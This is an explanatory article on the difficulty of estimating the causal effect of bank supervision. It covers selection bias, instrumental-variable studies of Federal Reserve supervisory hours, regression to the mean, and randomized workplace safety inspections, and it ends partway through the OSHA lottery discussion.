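# Why the causal effect of regulatory oversight is hard to measure: the case of bank supervision

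## What do bank supervisors do, and what would it mean to measure their effect?

Bank supervision is the work of officials who examine individual banks, judge how sound they are and press them to fix what is wrong. In the United States, three federal agencies do most of this work, alongside state authorities. They are the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. State governments began supervising banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government followed with the OCC in 1863. Economists have studied supervision much less than the rules banks must follow. The main difficulty in measuring its effect is working out what would have happened to the same banks under different supervision.

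### Supervision and regulation

Regulation and supervision are different, though much of the economics literature uses the words interchangeably. Regulation sets general rules for all banks of a given type on who may own them, what business they may do, and how much capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first) they must hold. Supervision deals with individual banks and goes beyond checking that they obey the rules. *Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner 2020), a research review by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, links the distinction to two kinds of information. An agency can write a rule about a capital ratio because the ratio is easy to verify. The quality of a bank's risk management takes effort to discover and judgment to assess, so someone has to examine the bank.

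In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, the legal scholar and former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo compares banks with polluters. An environmental agency can measure a chimney's emissions and check them against a limit. Tarullo argues that nobody can measure a bank's probability of failing, so an agency could not enforce a rule that banks run no more than, say, a 1% risk of failure. Regulators instead set requirements for stand-ins for risk, mainly capital and liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can quickly sell), and a bank can meet these requirements while its risk grows. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, which failed in the spring of 2023, appear to have complied with the applicable rules for most of the preceding years, with one possible exception. Economists can't observe a bank's probability of failing either, which makes it hard to study whether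 supervisors reduce it.

Governments supervise banks for two main reasons. First, deposit insurance protects savers when a bank fails, so savers have little reason to check what the bank does with their money, and the bank can fund large risks cheaply. Economists call this moral hazard. In the United States, federal supervision is some seventy years older than federal deposit insurance, so insurance can't be the whole explanation. Second, a failing bank hurts people who had no part in its decisions. It may default on its debts to other banks, or sell assets in a hurry and push down the price of similar assets that other banks hold. In a bad enough crisis, even sound businesses can't borrow. A bank's owners have no reason to count these losses when they decide how much risk to take.

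### What examiners do

The basic unit of bank supervision is the examination. Examiners read a bank's internal documents, question its auditors, risk managers and directors, and check transactions to see whether staff follow the bank's own policies. The OCC's *Bank Supervision Process*, an examiners' handbook, calls an on-site examination "full scope" when it is broad enough to support a complete set of ratings. Banks normally have an on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months if they are small and in good condition. In September 2026 the agencies raised the size limit for the longer cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). Examiners monitor these banks off-site between visits.

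Examiners summarize their findings in a CAMELS rating, a confidential score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component, then give the bank a composite score based on their overall judgment rather than an average. The agencies set common standards through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). In a review of ratings from 2000 to 2025, FFIEC (2026) reported that the management score had influenced the composite most, particularly in recent years. This matters when ratings are used as data, because management is arguably the component that depends most on an examiner's opinion.

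A poor rating means that the bank pays more for deposit insurance, needs approval to change its directors or senior managers, and may have to put off a merger or a new line of business.

The rating scale is also about to change. On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC published final revisions that tie ratings more closely to risks that would materially affect a bank's finances, though the agencies still have to adopt them (FFIEC, 2026). Under the version proposed in May, weak risk management would generally earn a management score of 3 or worse only if it led to material financial risk. A bank's score could therefore improve from 3 to 2 without any change in its practices, and a researcher who uses ratings as the outcome would have to separate this effect from real improvement.

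When examiners find a weakness, they can demand a correction, usually through a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a confidential list of steps the bank must take. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC narrowed the use of MRAs. Under their new rule, which the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises, examiners may issue an MRA only if the bank has broken a banking law, or if it has an imprudent practice that has materially harmed its finances or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the deposit insurance fund. Anything milder becomes a "supervisory observation", and the bank decides whether to act on it.

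Opponents of the rule objected that it would keep examiners from catching risks early, because sloppy procedures can be a warning of financial trouble. In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC and FDIC replied that these commenters had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match supervisory experience. This is a disagreement about cause and effect, and an appeal to experience is a weak way to settle it.

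If a bank ignores a private demand, the agencies can take public enforcement action. They can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it, or remove its officials. They can also end its deposit insurance, which in effect quickly closes it.

The OCC keeps examiners on site continuously at the institutions it supervises that have more than $500 billion in assets or a foreign parent, according to its *Large and Global Financial Institutions* page. According to an older OCC handbook, such banks operate on such a large scale that only full-time examiners can assess them continuously. But a team of regulators from other countries, which reviewed the OCC at the request of Thomas Curry, then its head, recommended moving resident examiners out of the biggest banks, as reported in American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*.

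### What counts as an effect

Suppose examiners spend extra time at a bank this year, and the bank has no trouble. To tell whether the extra time helped, one would need to know how the same bank would have fared this year without it, which cannot be observed.

Economists write the problem in a notation they took from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Take a bank $i$ and two degrees of supervision, 1 for closer and 0 for lighter. Let $Y_i(1)$ be the outcome the bank would have under closer supervision and $Y_i(0)$ the outcome it would have under lighter supervision. The outcome could be failure, coded 1 if the bank fails within three years and 0 if it survives. The causal effect of closer supervision on this bank is

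$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

A value of −1 means that closer supervision saves a bank that would otherwise have failed. A value of 0 means it makes no difference, and +1 means it brings down a bank that would have survived. Now let $D_i$ equal 1 if the bank in fact gets closer supervision and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome that anyone can observe is

$$Y_i = D_i\,Y_i(1) + (1 - D_i)\,Y_i(0)$$

Researchers can observe only one of the two potential outcomes for a bank at a given time. Collecting more data doesn't supply the other, which is called the counterfactual. Even a complete record of every bank for a century would contain only one outcome for each bank at each time.

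So researchers try to estimate averages. The average effect over all banks is $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, where $E$ means the average. The average effect over the banks that actually get closer supervision is $E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid D = 1]$. These can differ widely. Suppose 20 of 100 banks are weak and 80 are sound, and examiners watch only the weak ones closely. Suppose also that closer supervision cuts a weak bank's chance of failing from 30% to 20%, and would cut a sound bank's from 2% to 1.5%. The effect on the supervised banks is then a fall of 10 percentage points, while the average over all banks is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 2.4$ points. An agency considering whether to withdraw examiners from the weak banks should use the 10-point figure, but that figure would overstate the benefit of sending more examiners to the sound banks, where the gain is half a point.

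Researchers also have to choose which outcome, $Y$, to measure. Bank failure is the obvious candidate, but a bank that took no risk would hold only government bonds and lend to nobody. Tarullo notes that Congress has never specified how safe it wants supervisors to make banks. To judge whether a fall in failures is a net benefit, researchers therefore also have to measure any lending lost. Hirtle and Kovner conclude that more intensive supervision lowers risk with little effect on profits, but they find mixed evidence on whether it reduces lending.

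Supervisors often describe success in terms of what they do. *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* (2025), a working paper for the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, defines effectiveness as promoting sound banks by assessing risks promptly, identifying material shortcomings and making sure that banks fix them in time. This is a reasonable description of the job, but supervisors could do all of it at a bank that would have fixed the problem anyway, and then the effect of supervision on that bank, $\tau_i$, would be zero.

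The notation relies on two assumptions. The first is that bank $i$'s outcome depends on its own supervision but not on its competitors'. The second is that "closer supervision" means one specific thing, which is rarely true in banking.

### Any supervision, more of it, or stricter supervision

People who ask whether supervision works may mean any of three comparisons. A bank's outcome is $Y(h, s)$ when examiners spend $h$ hours on it with strictness $s$.

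- Does having any supervision help? This compares $Y(h, s)$ with the outcome for a bank that no examiner ever visits.
- Does more supervision help? This compares $Y(h + 100, s)$ with $Y(h, s)$, if the addition is 100 hours.
- Does stricter supervision help? This compares $Y(h, s')$ with $Y(h, s)$, where $s'$ is harsher than $s$ and the hours stay the same.

Modern American data are of very little use for measuring the value of having any supervision at all, because agencies examine every insured bank. That value also depends on which rules would remain without examiners. Tarullo points out that banks faced few detailed rules in the 1960s, so supervisors' judgment effectively determined how much risk of bank failure society accepted in exchange for lending. Binding capital requirements arrived only in 1985. Removing examiners in 1965 would therefore have eliminated most of the restraint on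 a bank's risk-taking, whereas today many detailed rules would remain, though nobody would be on site to check that the bank's figures are right.

For the most part, researchers can study only variation in the amount or strictness of supervision, so their results don't show the effect of having supervision rather than none. An extra 100 hours of examination might turn up nothing at a bank that examiners already know well. Removing all examiners from the same bank could still do great damage, because its managers would no longer expect anyone to look. Even if extra hours help a great deal at thinly examined banks, they may not help at a bank with a permanent team.

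Even "more" and "stricter" are loose descriptions. At least five things can vary:

- Hours, meaning the total examiner time a bank receives. Even the national total is hard to pin down, since, as Hirtle and Kovner note, the US agencies report their staff numbers on different bases. Tarullo cites press reports from October 2025 that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30%.
- Frequency, or how often examiners come. The September 2026 change to the examination cycle altered this for banks between $3 billion and $6 billion.
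- Strictness, which is how bad a rating or how demanding a correction follows from the same set of facts. The new MRA rule works here, and changes nothing about how often anyone visits.
- Closeness, in the plain geographical sense. Examiners based far from a bank lose time to travel and may know less about its local market.
- Permanent presence, where the same team works inside one bank all year.

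These dimensions of supervision affect banks in different ways. More hours let examiners read more loan files and find more hidden losses. More frequent visits shorten the time a problem has to grow. Strictness changes what a bank must do about a problem that examiners have found. A permanent team can learn things that aren't in any document, but it may also come to see the business as the bank's managers do. (Hirtle and Kovner report that recent work finds little sign of such "capture" in the United States and Europe.) The dimensions also depend on one another. A strict examiner with too few hours acts on poor information, and a thorough examiner who can't demand changes can only document the problems. An estimate of the effect of one dimension may be a decent guide to the effect of another, but researchers need to justify using it that way.

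Governments tend to change several parts of supervision at once, which makes the effect of each harder to isolate. A study that compared American banks before and after 2026 would measure the combined effect of staff cuts, longer gaps between visits and a higher threshold for issuing matters requiring attention (MRAs). According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026), its examiners have also had instructions since October 2025 to give less priority to procedural and documentation failings.

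### Four obstacles

Examiners spend more time on weak banks. The FFIEC describes CAMELS partly as a way to identify institutions that need heightened attention, and economists have built models of how agencies divide their hours among banks. In the invented example above, examiners prevent a third of the failures at weak banks, yet 20% of the closely supervised banks fail, compared with only 2% of the others. Comparing those two rates would wrongly suggest that supervision causes banks to fail.

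Bank failures are also rare, and they may happen long after the relevant supervision. The Federal Reserve reports that over 99% of US banks were well capitalised at the end of 2025, so even a large sample of banks may contain very few failures in a given year. Reviews of the three big failures of 2023 suggest that the shortcomings in their supervision had gone on for several years. By the time a bank fails, interest rates, managers and examiners may all have changed.

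The law also keeps examination reports, ratings and MRAs from the public, so outsiders often count public enforcement actions instead. Campbell (2026) reports in *Study shows decade-long decline in federal enforcement activity* that these have fallen steadily for a decade under both Republican and Democratic administrations. Outsiders can't tell from this count whether banks have become sounder, regulators have become gentler, or more disputes end in private.

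The last obstacle is that the effect of supervision is hard to measure at the largest banks. Legal cut-offs such as the $6 billion limit for the longer examination cycle are useful to researchers because banks just above and just below the line are otherwise much alike. But these banks are small, and the failure of one rarely threatens anyone else. The Federal Reserve lists eight American banking groups, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, as systemically important for the whole world. That is a tiny sample, and researchers have no similar but lightly supervised banks to compare them with.

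## Why do closely supervised banks look worse than others?

Examiners concentrate their hours on weak banks, so a naive reading of the data might suggest that "supervision generates large, complex, risky banks", as Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) put it in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*. Measuring supervision by its strictness instead of by hours has the same problem. *Supervising Failing banks* (2026), a set of slides on bank failures, describes supervisors' strictness and actions as endogenous, which in economics means that they depend on the conditions whose outcome they are supposed to explain.

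### The selection bias formula

In the same notation as before, with $Y$ now standing for distress, the raw gap between the distress rate of the closely watched banks ($D=1$) and that of the rest is

$$E[Y(1)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]$$

Now subtract and add $E[Y(0)\mid D=1]$, the distress rate that the closely watched banks would have had under light supervision. Regrouping gives

$$\underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid D=1]}_{\text{effect on the closely watched}}+\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

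Selection bias is the gap between closely supervised banks and other banks that would have existed even if supervisors had watched no bank closely. The raw data show only the sum of this gap and the effect of close supervision.

An invented example shows how badly the sum can mislead. Of 1,000 banks, 100 are risky and 900 are safe. Under light supervision, 20% of the risky banks and 2% of the safe ones would get into distress. Supervisors watch 80 of the risky banks and 90 of the safe ones closely, and this halves the distress rate of every bank they watch. The expected numbers are:

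| | Risky banks (in distress) | Safe banks (in distress) | All banks (in distress) | Distress rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely watched | 80 (8) | 90 (0.9) | 170 (8.9) | 5.2% |
| The rest | 20 (4) | 810 (16.2) | 830 (20.2) | 2.4% |

In this example, the closely watched banks get into distress more than twice as often as the others, although close supervision cuts their distress rate by about half. Under light supervision, 17.8 of these 170 banks, or 10.5%, would have got into distress, so the true effect is a fall of 5.2 percentage points. The selection bias is the difference between that 10.5% and the other banks' 2.4%, or about 8.0 points (the rates are rounded). Adding the effect and the bias gives the raw gap of +2.8 points. Close supervision would have to prevent more than three quarters of the distress among the closely watched banks before they looked safer than the rest.

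A larger sample would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer, but knowing which banks are risky would help. Nearly half of the closely watched banks are risky, compared with one in forty of the others, and this difference causes all of the bias. Among risky banks, the figures are 10% for those closely watched and 20% for the others. Among safe banks, they are 1% and 2%. Both of these comparisons are correct.

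### Why comparing banks with the same rating isn't enough

The natural remedy is to compare banks with the same supervisory rating. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, had the confidential data to do this. They matched the weekly hours that Federal Reserve supervisors report spending on each institution to ratings and financial reports. Their data cover 769 bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) with at least $1 billion in assets, between 1998 and 2014. The early records are thin, and they cover all twelve Federal Reserve districts only from 2006. Holding companies have their own ratings, on the same five-point scale as banks.

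The average company got about 1,500 hours of supervision a year, a little less than one full-time supervisor works. Companies with less than $10 billion in assets averaged about 300 hours, and larger ones almost 6,900.

Supervisors spend far more time on badly rated companies. A company rated 2 gets 1.6 times as many hours as a company of the same size rated 1. The multiple is 3.7 for a rating of 3, 5.4 for a 4 and 6.4 for a 5. Badly rated companies are also in more danger. The study's main outcome is "severe stress", which means that a company fails or is rated 4 or 5 at some point in the following year. The average probability of severe stress is 26% for companies rated 3 or worse and 1.6% for the rest, so the invented example is fairly realistic.

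When Eisenbach and colleagues compare companies of the same size and rating, the estimated effect of extra hours on severe stress is almost exactly zero. They argue that the comparison is still unfair because supervisors know more about a company than its rating shows, so the result doesn't mean the hours are wasted. A rating has only five levels, and supervisors don't update it continuously. If examiners rate a bank 3 in March and learn in September that its biggest borrower can't pay, they may send people immediately, while the rating stays at 3 for months.

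A second invented example shows how an effective policy can look useless. Take 100 banks, all rated 3. Supervisors have heard bad news about 50 of them, which each have a 30% chance of distress under light supervision. The other 50 each have a 10% chance. Supervisors closely watch 40 banks from the first group and 10 from the second, and close supervision again halves the risk. On average, 6.5 of the 50 closely watched banks get into distress, or 13%, compared with 7 of the other 50, or 14%. A researcher who sees the ratings but not the bad news finds a difference of one percentage point. The true effect is 13 percentage points, because 26% of the closely watched banks would have got into distress under light supervision.

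### The model and the direction of the bias

Eisenbach and colleagues turn this argument into two equations. The first describes distress. Each company $i$ has an index $y^*$, and it is in distress next year if the index is above zero:

$$y^*_{i,t+1}=\beta_0-\gamma\log H_{it}+\beta_A\log A_{it}+\beta_{r}+\eta_{it}+\varepsilon_{i,t+1}$$

Here $H$ is supervisory hours, $A$ is the company's assets and $\beta_r$ is the extra risk that goes with rating $r$. The number to estimate is $\gamma$, the protective effect of hours. The last two terms are news about the company. Supervisors learn $\eta$ during the year but the researcher never observes it, and $\varepsilon$ is a later shock that nobody foresees.

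The second equation describes how supervisors allocate hours:

$$\log H_{it}=\delta_0+\delta_A\log A_{it}+\delta_{r}+\delta_z Z_{it}+\delta_\eta\,\eta_{it},\qquad \delta_\eta>0$$

$Z$ stands for anything that changes supervisory hours for reasons unrelated to the company's risk. In the model, supervisors divide a fixed budget of hours among their companies to minimise distress, giving some companies more weight than others. An extra hour does more good at a company that is closer to trouble, so supervisors spend more hours on a company when they get bad news about it, which makes $\delta_\eta$ positive.

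The unobserved news $\eta$ appears in both equations. It raises the risk of distress and it raises hours, so hours and risk go up together even if hours reduce risk. For an ordinary linear regression that controls for size and rating, the estimated coefficient on log hours would be

$$-\gamma+\frac{\delta_\eta\,\sigma_\eta^2}{\delta_\eta^2\,\sigma_\eta^2+\delta_z^2\,\sigma_z^2}$$

where $\sigma_\eta^2$ is the variance of the news and $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance of $Z$ that size and rating don't explain. The true coefficient is negative and the added term is positive, so the estimate moves towards zero and may cross it. Eisenbach and colleagues use a probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, in which the bias has the same direction.

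The added term is zero if supervisors have no private information, because then $\sigma_\eta^2$ is zero. A researcher who uses only ratings can therefore get the right answer when supervisors know nothing beyond the ratings, but will tend to get it wrong when supervisors know more and act on it. This makes it hard to judge an agency by its record. *The Economics of Bank Supervision*, an earlier version of the study, also shows in theory that there are limits to how well later outcomes can reveal supervisors' success.

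The more hours vary for reasons unrelated to risk, the larger the denominator and the smaller the bias. A researcher who can observe $Z$ can do better still by using only the variation in hours that comes from $Z$.

### What an instrument does

An instrument is a variable that shifts supervision but affects the outcome in no other way. In the simplest case the outcome is $Y=\beta H+u$, where $u$ is everything else that matters, including the news that only supervisors have. Taking the covariance of both sides with an instrument $Z$ gives

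$$\operatorname{cov}(Y,Z)=\beta\operatorname{cov}(H,Z)+\operatorname{cov}(u,Z)$$

If $Z$ is unrelated to $u$, the last term is zero and $\beta=\operatorname{cov}(Y,Z)/\operatorname{cov}(H,Z)$. Suppose companies in busy districts get 20% fewer hours than similar companies elsewhere, and their distress rate is half a point higher. If being in a busy district affects distress only through hours, then cutting hours by 20% raises the distress rate by half a point.

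Researchers can check directly whether $Z$ moves hours, but they have to argue that $Z$ is unrelated to $u$, because they don't observe $u$. If $Z$ affects the outcome other than through hours, the estimate is wrong by $\operatorname{cov}(u,Z)/\operatorname{cov}(H,Z)$. When $Z$ moves hours only slightly, the denominator is small, so even a small covariance between $Z$ and $u$ produces a large error.

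An instrument also measures the effect of supervision only for the companies whose supervisory hours it changes. Economists call this a local effect. Eisenbach and colleagues use three instruments that affect different kinds of company.

#### The workload elsewhere in the district

Each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks supervises the holding companies in its own district, and its staff provide 95% of the supervisory hours that a company receives. Supervisors have less time for a company when the others in its district need more attention. For example, if the other companies are 10% larger on average and supervisors spend no more time on them, the company gets about 7% fewer hours. The instrument combines the average hours, size and ratings of all the other companies in the district that year.

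This method assumes that the condition of the other companies is linked to this company's only through examiners' time. A regional slump could violate that assumption. If property prices collapse across a district, the neighbours need more attention and this company's own loans go bad as well. Hours per company then fall just as distress rises, which makes supervision look more useful than it is. The economists' main defence is that they control for the company's current rating, which should reflect a slump. This is only a partial defence, because their whole argument depends on the rating being an incomplete record of what supervisors know. The results are similar when they add financial measures of risk and allow for permanent differences between districts. That is reassuring, although allowing for permanent differences doesn't account for a slump in one particular year.

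They also consider a bias in the other direction. If supervisors could get more staff when they expected trouble, hours would rise with risk. A rise in a district's total hours should then predict worse ratings or more distress there later, but they report that it doesn't.

#### Size rank within the district

The largest companies in a district get extra attention from supervisors even when they aren't especially large by national standards. At the end of 2014, a company with $15 billion in assets ranked third in the St. Louis district, while the fifth-largest company in the New York district had more than $500 billion. Companies in or near the top five get 86% more supervisory hours than others of the same size and rating. Hirtle and colleagues were the first to use this pattern, comparing large companies of the same size but different rank.

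The instrument works only if being large relative to other local banks affects safety solely through the extra supervision, but it could easily affect safety in other ways. A dominant local bank may face less competition. It may also have a more valuable franchise, meaning the future profits its owners would lose if it failed, which gives it a reason to be careful. Such a bank would be safer even without the extra examiners, so the estimate would again overstate the benefit of supervision. Hirtle and colleagues checked this by matching companies on local market share and, in a further test, on recent profits, growth and stock-market value relative to book value. Their main conclusions held, but they concede that they can't rule out competition, franchise value or some other unobserved difference as part of the explanation.

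Size rank also has a statistical weakness. Researchers usually use an F-statistic to judge whether an instrument affects supervisory hours strongly enough. For severe stress, the test that Eisenbach and colleagues adopt requires a value of 23.1, but size rank reaches only 15.8. The other two instruments pass comfortably.

#### The two-year examination cycle

The third instrument affects small companies. Those with less than $10 billion in assets, a simple structure and a rating of 1 or 2 need an examination only every second year. A company that had one last year will probably get little attention this year, whatever its condition. Each additional examination last year goes with about 47% fewer hours this year. (The economists' text gives 63%, which treats a coefficient on a log scale as a percentage.)

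This instrument requires that, given the ratings, last year's examinations carry no information about this year's trouble. The cycle is a bureaucratic rule, so this is more believable than the assumptions behind the other two instruments, but it could still be wrong. About a fifth of the time, supervisors do more than the minimum at these companies, presumably often because something worried them. Last year's examination may also have fixed problems that would otherwise have surfaced later. The companies with few hours this year would then be safer because of that examination, and the estimate would understate the value of supervision.

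### What the estimates show

The table shows the estimated change in the probability of severe stress for 2.7 times as many hours (one extra unit of log hours). The average probability is 5.3%.

| Source of variation in hours | Change in severe stress (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Workload elsewhere in the district | −1.9 |
| Size rank within the district | −5.9 |
| Two-year examination cycle | −3.0 |
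| All three together | −2.3 |
| No instrument | 0.0 |

Eisenbach and colleagues take the combined result to mean that doubling hours lowers the probability by 2.3 points, close to half of the average. But that figure is for one unit of log hours, and a doubling is only 0.69 of a unit, so the fall would be about 1.6 points, or 30% of the average, which is still a big effect. The fall is close to zero at companies rated 1 and about 8 points per unit of log hours at companies rated 3 or worse.

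Hirtle and colleagues found that the relationship between hours and bad loans reversed when they used size rank as an instrument in data from 2006 to 2014. Without the instrument, one extra unit of log hours was associated with a share of bad loans 0.31 percentage points higher, lower profits and more volatile earnings. With the instrument, it was associated with a share of bad loans 1.40 points lower. The average share was about 2.5%.

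The direction of these estimates is more reliable than their size. The size-rank estimate of 5.9 percentage points is larger than the average probability of severe stress, so it can't be the effect at a typical company. The same problem affects the results for failure, where the estimated fall is 1.2 percentage points but the average probability is only 0.5% a year.

The economists use that failure estimate in a rough calculation of costs and benefits. They estimate that a 1% increase in the Federal Reserve's supervision budget would cost $16 million and cut the probability of failure by 0.012 percentage points. Applied to $19 trillion of assets, with bankruptcy costs of about 12%, this would save roughly $270 million a year. But most of those assets belong to large companies, which seldom fail. The average probability of failure in their data, weighted by assets, is 0.08%, so the calculation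 implies that 1% more supervision hours would prevent about 15% of expected failures. Supervision may well be worth more than it costs, but this calculation is weak evidence for it.

The three instruments affect different companies, and their estimates never differ by a statistically significant amount. This agreement supports the estimates, but less strongly if the instruments are biased in the same direction. A regional slump and a valuable local franchise would both make supervision look better than it is.

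Comparing companies with the same rating could further exaggerate the benefit of supervision. Eisenbach and colleagues use the rating at the end of the year in which supervisors spent the hours, and those hours can change the rating. A thorough examination may uncover hidden losses and worsen a rating from 2 to 4. Among companies that end the year with a 2, those just examined are therefore mostly sound, while some of the others have undiscovered losses. The recently examined companies would then do better the next year even if the examiners had fixed nothing. This matters most for the two-year cycle, because it mainly shifts hours spent on scheduled examinations. With that instrument alone, the estimated effect on the chance of very low profits, an outcome that doesn't depend on a supervisor's rating, is 1.5 points and isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect on failures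 is clear, but undiscovered losses could contribute to that too.

On balance, the study makes a good case that the estimate of zero is too pessimistic. Supervisors demonstrably send more hours to worse companies, and it would be strange if they ignored everything they had learned since the last rating. It makes a weaker case for any particular figure, and the true effect of doubling hours is plausibly smaller than 1.6 points. (The economists also use the model to simulate moving hours from some companies to others, which depends on these same estimates.)

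### The opposite bias: banks that would have recovered anyway

Comparing each bank with its own past removes the effect of permanent differences in risk, because a bank that is always riskier than its neighbours is riskier both before and after an examination. But examiners also respond to temporary trouble, which would have passed without them, so a before-and-after comparison makes them look more effective than they are.

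Suppose a bank's share of bad loans in year $t$ is $X_t=m+e_t$. The first part, $m$, is the bank's normal level, which differs between banks. The second, $e_t$, is that year's luck, which averages zero and has no connection with the next year's luck. Examiners go to banks where $X_t$ is high. Some of those banks have a high $m$, but on average they have also had bad luck, and there is no reason to expect it to repeat. If $\mu$ is the average across all banks, the best linear forecast for a bank at level $x$ is

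$$E[X_{t+1}\mid X_t=x]=\mu+\rho\,(x-\mu),\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Because $\rho$ is less than 1, the forecast is closer to the average than the current level is. This is regression to the mean, and it happens even if no one acts.

Suppose the average bank has 2% bad loans, $\rho$ is 0.6, and examiners arrive at a bank that has 7%. The forecast for next year is $2+0.6\times5=5$ percent, so the share should fall by two points without any examination. If the examination lowers it by another half point, the bank ends up at 4.5%. A before-and-after comparison would then put the effect of the examination at 2.5 points, five times its true size. If the examination had no effect, the comparison would still give an estimate of two points.

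Because examiners focus on troubled banks, estimates of their effect can be wrong in opposite directions. When a researcher compares one bank with another, lasting differences between the banks make examiners look harmful. Comparing the same bank before and after closer supervision makes them look effective, because some of the trouble was temporary bad luck and would have passed anyway. Evaluations of job training face a similar problem, because people tend to enrol just after their earnings have dropped, and many would have found better work without the training.

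Banks don't always recover the next year, however. The formula assumes that luck in one year is unrelated to luck in the next, but in a banking crisis the two are related. Ratings began to deteriorate in 2007, and by 2010 almost a third of the banks supervised by the Federal Reserve were rated 3 or worse, according to figures cited by Eisenbach and colleagues. A bank that received extra examiners in 2008 could well have been in worse shape in 2009, however good the examiners were. A before-and-after study of that period could make supervision look useless, while the same study during a recovery would make it look excellent.

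Subtracting the change at other banks over the same period accounts for the general state of the economy, but not for regression to the mean if those banks were healthy to begin with, because they had no bad luck to recover from. The right comparison is with banks that looked equally bad at the same time, to both supervisors and the researcher, but that supervisors left alone. Such banks are rare if supervisors are doing their job.

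## What happens when inspections are assigned at random?

An agency can create the missing comparison group by using a lottery to choose which of several equally bad-looking firms to inspect. The firms not chosen show what would have happened to the others without an inspection. Few agencies have done this. The best evidence comes from American workplaces and from polluting plants in India. Among bank supervisors, the Bank of Italy has come close, with a selection rule that works somewhat like a lottery.

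### Why a lottery removes selection bias

Selection bias is $E[Y(0)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]$, the gap in distress that would have existed between the two groups even if both had been under light supervision. When a lottery assigns $D$, a bank's prospects don't affect whether it is inspected, so both terms equal the overall average $E[Y(0)]$ and the bias is zero. The raw gap then equals $E[Y(1)-Y(0)]$, the average effect of inspection over all the banks in the lottery.

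Random assignment balances the groups even on things the researcher can't see. Examiners may have heard that a bank's biggest borrower is in trouble, but that news doesn't affect the bank's chance of being inspected. Temporary bad luck is also equally common in both groups, so both recover from it at the same rate and regression to the mean cancels out. The groups will still differ somewhat by chance, but that error shrinks as the sample grows, whereas selection bias doesn't.

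The chances don't have to be equal. An agency can sort banks by some observed trait $X$, such as their rating, and give the weak ones a higher chance of inspection. As long as the draw is random within each group, a researcher can compare banks within groups and then average:

$$\sum_x P(X=x)\,\big(E[Y\mid D=1,X=x]-E[Y\mid D=0,X=x]\big)$$

In the first invented example above, supervisors closely watched 80 of 100 risky banks and 90 of 900 safe ones. If they had chosen the banks within each group at random, they would have had a valid experiment while still concentrating on the risky banks. The only requirement is that each bank's chance of inspection is above zero and below 100 percent.

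In practice, inspectors skip some of the firms drawn in the lottery and visit some that weren't. Dropping those firms from the study would bring back selection bias, because inspectors had reasons for skipping or visiting them. Researchers instead compare all the firms that were drawn with all those in the lottery that weren't, whether or not they were inspected. This gives the "intention-to-treat" effect. Dividing it by the difference in inspection rates between the two groups gives the effect of an inspection. This is the instrument formula again, with the lottery as $Z$.

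### Safety inspections in American workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024). Because most workplaces aren't inspected anyway, randomly choosing which ones to inspect is easier to defend than it would be for banks.

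California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that had no such inspection, matched by industry, region and, as closely as possible, number of employees. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections cut annual injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The decline lasted for at least five years, the longest period studied. Levine, Toffel and Johnson counted workers' compensation claims instead of using employers' injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep more complete logs.

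The inspections did no detectable harm to business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimated effect on employment is a rise of 2.7% (95% confidence interval −0.5% to +5.8%), so substantial job losses are unlikely. The evidence on sales is much weaker, because the interval runs from −8.4% to +8.8%.

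Levine was a bit generous when he told Congress that this was a randomised trial, the "gold standard" for evaluation. The US Department of Labor reviewed *Randomized Government Safety Inspections* and rated its causal evidence only "moderate". The economists didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its names, so they couldn't tell which firms had been in the draw but not selected, and had to pick controls from uninspected firms in general. Inspectors also had some say over which of the selected firms they visited, and may have passed over some for reasons related to safety. But the inspected firms and the controls had similar injury records and trends beforehand, which makes a large bias less likely.

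The same economists later found a federal program that selected workplaces by a true lottery. Each year OSHA made a list of roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates, and a second list of about 7,000 with the next highest. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel explain that a local office that couldn't inspect its whole first list entered the number of workplaces it could inspect, and software drew that many names at random. Offices that finished the first list did the same with the second. Employers didn't know their workplaces were on a list until an inspector arrived.

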